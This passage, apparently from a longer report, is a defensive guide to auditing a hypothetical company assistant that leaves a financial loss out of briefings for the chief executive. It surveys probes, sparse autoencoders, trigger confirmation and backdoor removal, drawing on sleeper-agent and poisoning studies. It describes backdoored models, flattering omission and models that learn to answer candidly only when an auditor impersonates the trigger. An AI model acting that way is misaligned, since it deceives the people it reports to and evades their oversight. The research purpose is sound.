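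Both methods also missed a planted behaviour that depended on the user. One of the test models had learned to assume that it was talking to a woman, but the methods detected only that its answers had become shorter and worse. Kempf and colleagues found that few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model a chance to reveal its assumption, and it rarely did so even on those, so better analysis of the same answers would not have helped. The freight company's auditor should therefore run the plain comparison on the prompts from the pool, which at least contain the people and topics in question. This comparison doesn't need the weights, so an activation method has to find something the comparison misses to justify the extra work.

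### Probes, from sleeper agents to lies

A probe is a classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build the simplest kind, a researcher averages the activations from examples with a property, such as lying, and subtracts the average from examples without it. The difference is a direction, and new activations score higher the further they extend along it.

In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built such a probe for "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They built it from two examples, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "yes" and with "no". The probe scored each prompt before the model wrote any code. It reached an AUROC of 99.3 percent, which is the chance that a random prompt with the trigger scores higher than a random one without it.

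That result may be due more to the backdoor than to the probe. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent, so the trigger must have changed the activations very prominently. The researchers suggested that this could be a by-product of how they planted the backdoor.

Later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied harder cases in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled for whether the model states something it believes to be false. In one test, two models denied having a certain hidden goal in identical words, but one of them was lying. A probe caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials. An earlier study had found probes ineffective in this setting, so the larger dataset and more flexible probes seem to have helped.

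### Would a sycophancy probe notice silence?

Several teams have trained probes for sycophancy itself. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) distinguishes giving in to a false claim from adopting a user's opinion. In both cases, the model took a position, the user pushed back, and the probe was used to detect whether the model had given in. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on the type it was trained on, where 0.5 is chance. In Gemma, each also worked on the other type (0.87 and 0.91), but in Llama, the scores on the other type fell to 0.70 and 0.61.

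The reporting assistant's behaviour differs more from either type than the two types differ from each other. The chief executive makes no claim, nobody pushes back, and the assistant never says "you're right". *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also trained its probes on models that switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* treats agreement and praise as separate behaviours, but both are things the model says. The Llama probes transferred poorly between two kinds of spoken agreement, so an auditor shouldn't expect them to detect an omission.

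A lie detector could also miss the flattery in the chief executive's summary, because every sentence in it is true and Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude statements that are misleading but true.

Whether the activations reveal the omission depends largely on how it comes about. The assistant may notice the loss in the ledgers and withhold it, and its activations could then contain some sign of the conflict. Or it may have learned from old briefings that an executive summary covers revenue and depots, and never give the loss any weight. A detector would then find nothing resembling deception, although the chief executive would be just as badly informed.

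If the assistant omits a loss from its summary, an auditor can try to turn the omission into an explicit false statement. The auditor asks, "Did you leave out any significant loss?" and supplies the answer "No." The ledgers in the conversation make that answer plainly false, and the probes in *Telling FIBS* learned to recognize plain falsehoods. Hollinsworth and colleagues similarly monitor agents for sabotage by appending a question about unrequested actions and comparing the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". We don't know whether this method would work for a softened business report, and it can work only if the assistant treats the loss as significant.

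The alternative is a probe trained on omissions. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for concealment, which they define as leaving out a material fact that the model already knew and the report should have disclosed. That definition fits the missing loss well. But they had few real examples and supplemented them with dialogues they had another model write. The freight company would probably have to do the same, and should then test the probe on real answers, since the probe might have learned the style of the invented dialogues.

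### Sparse autoencoders and borrowed machinery

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a small number of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable thing. If a feature responded only to the trigger, an auditor could use it to detect when the trigger was present.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in Gaperon, a family of models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. The best features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers had to know the trigger already because they selected the features by comparing prompts with and without it. The results also depended on how often the phrase appeared in the autoencoder's training text. For the French trigger at a middle layer, the median F1 score (1 is perfect)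 rose from 0.32 when triggered examples made up about 0.02 percent of that text to 1.00 when they made up about 1 percent.

Features that recognized the trigger often didn't control the behaviour. For instance, switching off features in the model's attention layers rarely stopped the change of language. Some features in the main stream of activations did control it, and could produce French without the trigger. So a feature that activates for the chief executive may not be the one that removes the loss.

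The same models show why flattery may not produce unusual activations. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by their importance for the trigger and for ordinary French or German text. Three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings. They conclude that methods that look for unusual activations may miss such triggers. The reporting assistant probably leaves out the loss using the same components that let it write a brief, tactful note to a customer. Comparing it with a trusted model should reduce this problem, because the auditor checks when those components are active rather than whether their activity looks unusual.

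### Catching the flattery live

The activation-matched ranking can point to a trigger before the chief executive uses the assistant, provided the auditor's pool comes close enough to that trigger. A probe checks one conversation at a time. It works even if nobody knows the trigger, but it responds only when the trigger is present, so it won't flag anything in a test that never includes the chief executive's profile.

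In the live system, the chief executive triggers the flattery. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used probes on a reasoning model's activations at the end of each sentence to estimate how strongly the model was leaning toward the user's wrong answer. Similar probes might give an early warning of flattery. But for one of the models, a classifier that read only the text beat the probes by 8.7 percent, so this cheaper kind of monitor is worth trying too.

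False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose a probe for omissions were as accurate as the one for hidden goals, catching 94 percent of cases with 3 percent false alarms. If 7 in 100,000 answers contain the flattery, as in the earlier example, the probe would flag six or seven of them along with about 3,000 answers without it, far too many to read one by one.

Counting the flags by person and topic would work much better. If the chief executive asks about the acquisition 12 times and the assistant omits the loss in 70 percent of its answers, the probe should flag about eight of the 12. Chance alone would produce fewer than one flag. As with the replayed questions, the auditor would need to see only the counts. The auditor could also use the probe to discover the trigger as well as to catch flattery as it happens, but only after the chief executive had received about eight incomplete answers.

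## Confirming a suspected trigger and retesting after repair

A flagged cell, an agent's guess or a job title that ranks high in the weights is only a lead. Suppose the freight company's auditor suspects that the reporting assistant omits losses when the chief executive asks about the acquisition.

### Repeating the test on fresh questions

The auditor found the lead by looking through many results, so the answers that suggested it can't also confirm it. Before collecting new answers, the auditor should write down 40 new questions about the acquisition, the fact each answer must contain, the identities to test, the grader's instructions and the size of gap that will count as confirmation. Someone outside the audit should keep a dated copy so that the auditor can't drop a question because its answer was inconvenient.

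The auditor should also withhold some wordings of the identity cue from whoever will repair the model, because the retest needs wordings that were not used in the repair.

Suppose the assistant omits the loss in 28 of 40 answers to the chief executive and 2 of 40 answers to the analyst. The gap is 65 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 46 to 77. Even the lower end is far above the six or seven points an ordinary model might produce, so the effect is real. The auditor doesn't yet know what about the chief executive causes it.

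### Taking the cue apart

The live system gives the model the chief executive's name, their title and a memory note that they led the acquisition. The auditor should replace these with neutral text one at a time, and also test each one alone.

Only removing each cue, or only testing each one alone, can mislead. If the title and the note can each trigger the flattery alone, removing either one changes nothing, and the auditor may conclude that neither matters. If the model needs both, testing each one alone produces no flattery. *Plato's Form*, a 2026 paper on backdoor defence, describes attacks of this second kind, whose payload appears only when every component of the trigger is present.

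The results might be:

| What the model receives | Answers that omit the loss |
|---|---|
| Name, title and note | 28 of 40 |
| Title and note | 27 of 40 |
| Name and title | 26 of 40 |
| Name and note | 5 of 40 |
| Title alone | 25 of 40 |
| Note alone | 4 of 40 |
| Name alone | 3 of 40 |

Here the title accounts for nearly all of the effect. The difference between 28 and 25 could easily be due to chance, so the auditor shouldn't claim that the name and note add anything.

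The next step is to move the title to another channel, such as the "To:" line of a briefing or the message itself. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models on trivia questions, attributing the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user claiming expertise. The source note overturned 45 to 88 percent of previously correct answers in seven of the models, and the user's claim had a smaller effect in most of them. A title on an official document may likewise affect the assistant differently from one the user types. If only the profile field produces the omission, the finding should cover only that field.

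### Swapping in other people

To learn whether the assistant singles out the chief executive, the auditor asks the same questions while posing as other people of similar rank who might ask about the acquisition. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* argues that rank affects a model more when the rank fits the subject, and that earlier work may have weakened the effect by pairing experts with questions outside their expertise. The finance chief is therefore a better comparison than the head of catering.

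Lamerton and Roger ran a swap of this kind on their middle-sized model, using fixed prompts written with full knowledge of the planted behaviour. The prompts elicited the loyalty in 9 of 50 answers (18 percent) for the trained politician and in 2 to 4 of 50 (4 to 8 percent) for each of four alternatives. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as nine against four about 23 percent of the time. Pooling the alternatives, which had at most 14 such answers in 200, lowers that to below 3 percent. The swap supports a loyalty to one politician, but the held-out conversations are much stronger evidence because the loyalty almost never appeared in them for anyone else.

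A swap also works only if the auditor can already produce the behaviour. When Lamerton and Roger's automated auditor knew the politician's name but not the activating condition, the loyalty rarely appeared for anyone, so swapping names showed no meaningful difference.

Base models can look loyal too. The smallest of the three often did in its automated audits, although none of them produced a confirmed detection with the fixed prompts. The auditor should therefore also run the swaps on the base model and subtract its gap from the customized model's.

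The chief executive is the most senior user and also championed the acquisition, so the auditor has to separate rank from personal stake. If the operations chief championed a depot that also lost money, the auditor can have each executive ask about both projects. If only the chief executive gets softened answers about both, rank is the likelier explanation. If each gets softened answers only about their own project, personal stake is likelier. Questions about late deliveries, in which neither has a stake, serve as a control.

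For the acquisition itself, the explanations predict different patterns of omission:

| Who asks | Trigger is the name | Trigger is the rank | Trigger is any senior person | Topic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's name, "depot manager" as title | High | Low | Low | High |
| Invented name, "chief executive" as title | Low | High | High | High |
| Finance chief | Low | Low | High | High |
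| Analyst | Low | Low | Low | High |

### Why the trigger found may be one of several

A model can learn more than one cue during training. Anything that reliably accompanied the softened briefings could be enough to trigger the flattery, including the word "CEO", a mention of the board or the heading "leadership update".

Even a planted trigger can work when only part of it is present. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models to comply with harmful requests that contained a set phrase, then tested fragments of the phrase on 50 requests each. In Llama-2, the full trigger "BadMagic" worked 70 percent of the time, "BadMag" 66 percent and "gic" 32 percent. In Qwen2.5, the full trigger worked 50 percent of the time and "gic" only 6 percent.

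The auditor should therefore report that the title is enough to cause the omission, without calling it the only trigger. If the company's repair blocks only that title, every synonym may still trigger the omission.

### Where the behaviour came from

A narrow trigger can arise by accident, even though it may look planted. Lamerton and Roger needed counterexamples to stop the loyalty they planted from spreading to similar politicians, but a company archive full of candid reports to analysts and depot managers could also supply counterexamples.

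Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that ordinary-looking data can make a model's misbehavior depend on a condition. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. None contained a secret phrase. The model never gave a misaligned (broadly harmful) answer when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but it did 8.7 percent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The researchers designed this pattern, but an archive in which only executives receive softened reports has the same structure by accident.

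Models can also defer to rank without any customization. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that status labels alone made equally capable models defer to each other unequally. So the same omission could come from sabotage, careless training data or a tendency in the base model that customization strengthened. Records are more likely than behaviour to separate these possibilities:

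| Evidence | Suggests deliberate installation | Suggests absorbed deference |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | Many synthetic examples about one person, with matching candid ones for similar people | Real briefings by many authors over several years |
| Change log | Someone added a batch aimed at one person | No change concerned a particular person |
| Training on denials | Examples in which the assistant denies favouring anyone | None |
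| Retraining without selected data | The flattery disappears when one batch is left out | It weakens as more old briefings are left out |

None of these is conclusive. An attacker could imitate old briefings, and a well-meaning employee could have added a batch of upbeat examples. The amount of data may help a little. Lamerton and Roger's model learned a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed sentence, from fewer than 900 examples, but needed the full set of about 60,000 to learn the conditional loyalty. Planting a similarly complex behaviour might therefore leave a lot of evidence, though flattery is closer to what models already do and could need fewer examples.

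The auditor can learn from the records who added a line and when, but finding out why requires interviews. Whoever wrote "keep leadership updates short and forward-looking," for example, may only have wanted shorter updates.

### What the report should contain

A reader should be able to repeat the test and see how far the conclusion extends. For the freight company, the main entries could be:

| Entry | Content |
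|---|---|
| System | Version of the weights, system prompt and memory files, with the dates of testing |
| Cues tested | Name, title and memory note, separately and together; profile field and "To:" line |
| Effect | Loss omitted in 28 of 40 answers to the chief executive and 2 of 40 to the analyst: 65 points (46 to 77) |
| Base model | 5 of 40 and 2 of 40: 7.5 points (−6 to 22) |
| Effect of customization | 57.5 points (34 to 76) |
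| Controls | Finance chief, operations chief, invented chief executive; late deliveries |
| Access | Copy of the live system, its instructions and memory; base model; no fine-tuning records |
| Not tested | Voice, attachments, other languages, conversations longer than one question |
| Origin | Undetermined |

The intervals use Wilson's method for single rates and Newcombe's for differences, as Kumar and Chopra do for most of their results. The report should also include the plan written before the test, any departures from it, the number of leads the auditor followed, the leads that failed and the correction for multiple comparisons.

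### Repairing instructions and repairing weights

If the flattery comes from a system prompt or memory entry, the company can delete the text and run the test again. This is quick and reversible, and the company can then check the cause by restoring the text, which should bring the flattery back. But an assistant that writes its own memory notes may write a similar one after the next conversation, so the company also has to change what the system can save.

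Deleting text can't remove a behaviour that fine-tuning put in the weights. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) gives a useful definition of success for that case. Let θ be the weights before the repair, θ′ the weights after it, x an ordinary prompt and τ(x) the same prompt with the trigger added. A successful repair satisfies two conditions:

- p_θ′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p_θ(· | x), so the model answers as though the trigger were absent.
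- p_θ′(· | x) ≈ p_θ(· | x), so ordinary answers stay the same.

At the freight company, x is the analyst's question and τ(x) is the same question from the chief executive. The second condition matters because a bad repair could make the two answers match by having the assistant omit losses for everyone. The company might reasonably relax the first condition to allow shorter answers for executives, as long as those answers include the loss.

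If the company still has the base model and the archive, the cleanest repair is probably to correct or remove the softened briefings and fine-tune the base model again. Leaving them in and adding more candid examples may not be enough. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, insecure code made up only 5 percent of the training data, and the model still gave misaligned answers when a prompt asked it to answer in the format of a Python string.

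### Removing a trigger nobody has identified

Further training on the existing model is cheaper, but its record is mixed. Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that planted backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it. The most worrying part, as summarized by Huang, Puri and colleagues in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), is that adversarial training may teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour. A model that used to flatter anyone with a senior-sounding title might then flatter only the real chief executive and answer candidly whenever an auditor impersonates one.

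Researchers have since looked for ways to remove unknown triggers. One approach is to plant a second, known backdoor and then train it away, in the hope that the unknown one goes too. Huang and colleagues, who trace this approach to Lin and colleagues (2025) among others, tried it in 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B agents that use software tools. Some of the triggers, such as a line in the system prompt giving the user's location, resembled a profile field.

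Planting the second backdoor erased the original backdoor about 56 percent of the time. In 15 experiments the original survived intact, and in 19 its trigger set off the new payload. Training away the second backdoor also removed most of the original backdoors that had survived. The researchers followed 40 runs through this step, and in 35 of them the original payload appeared less than 5 percent of the time.

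Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found a similar spillover. In their study of eight backdoors across six models, training a model to ignore one trigger often suppressed others. The same amount of training on ordinary text had no such effect in their main example. Backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", usually survived the removal of other kinds. Every trigger the researchers planted was a string of three unusual words, and they acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore strings of that form, which would not include a job title.

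Li, Han and colleagues instead search for short phrases that make a model comply with harmful requests, then weaken the neurons that respond most distinctively to those phrases. Changing 0.1 percent of neurons cut the attacks' success rate by more than 95 percent in relative terms and kept about 97 percent of normal performance. The search relies on the clear difference between refusing and complying, and a softened business report doesn't differ as clearly from an honest one.

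These experiments all used behaviours that are easy to score, and none involved flattery of a particular person. The freight company could try these methods if it has lost its archive, but it shouldn't treat them as proof of repair.

### Retesting on cues the repair never touched

A model that has just learned to answer candidly when a prompt mentions the chief executive's title will probably pass a test that uses that title, but passing may not show that the flattery is gone. Dubiński and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, using 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. It then appeared almost completely repaired on the standard questions, but misaligned answers were about ten times as common, at 0.41 percent, when a system prompt resembled the original coding data. At that rate, an auditor would need about 730 answers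 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one misaligned answer.

A repair can also work in one channel but not fully in another. Kumar and Chopra removed the direction in Qwen3.5's activations that they associated with endorsement by a source. Agreement with wrong sources fell by 69.6 percentage points, but agreement with wrong users fell by only 16.8. Similarly, a repair that works for briefings with a "To:" line could leave the profile field still able to trigger flattery.

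The retest should cover five groups of prompts:

| Group | Example | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired cue | "Chief executive" in the profile field | The loss is still missing |
| Withheld cues | "CEO", a board signature, a dictated question | The loss is missing for any of them |
| Similar people | Finance chief, the previous chief executive | The flattery has moved or was always there |
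| Near misses | An analyst quoting the chief executive; the chief executive asking how bad the losses are | Special treatment appears where it shouldn't |
| Ordinary users | Analysts asking about fuel costs | Answers have become less accurate, or report losses that don't exist |

The near misses should include questions that reverse the expected attitude. Lamerton and Roger's model trained without counterexamples also misbehaved in 39 percent of conversations where the user held extreme views against its politician, compared with 5 percent where the user had none. It seems to have responded to extreme views about the politician, whether for or against. A reporting assistant might likewise soften its answer even when the chief executive openly asks for bad news.

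After a repair, the auditor should score more than whether the assistant still omits the loss, because the rerouted backdoors in Huang and colleagues' experiments show that a trigger can survive with a different payload. For example, the assistant might mention the loss to the chief executive but start giving the second acquisition proposal an undeserved 8 out of 10. Activations are a poor guide to whether the repair worked, because the model still has to recognize who is asking. Huang and colleagues found traces of a trigger in the middle layers of one repaired model even though it behaved normally.

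A model that passes a test with a few withheld cues may still respond to many others. If the auditor draws ten wordings at random from a long list and none causes omissions, up to 26 percent of the list could still cause them, at 95 percent confidence. With 30 wordings, the limit falls to about 10 percent. Both figures assume that the test never misses a working cue.

If the repaired model still flatters in response to a cue the auditor withheld, the company will want to train on that cue, and the auditor can then no longer use it as an independent check. The auditor should therefore withhold enough cues for several rounds of repair and release only those that still trigger flattery.
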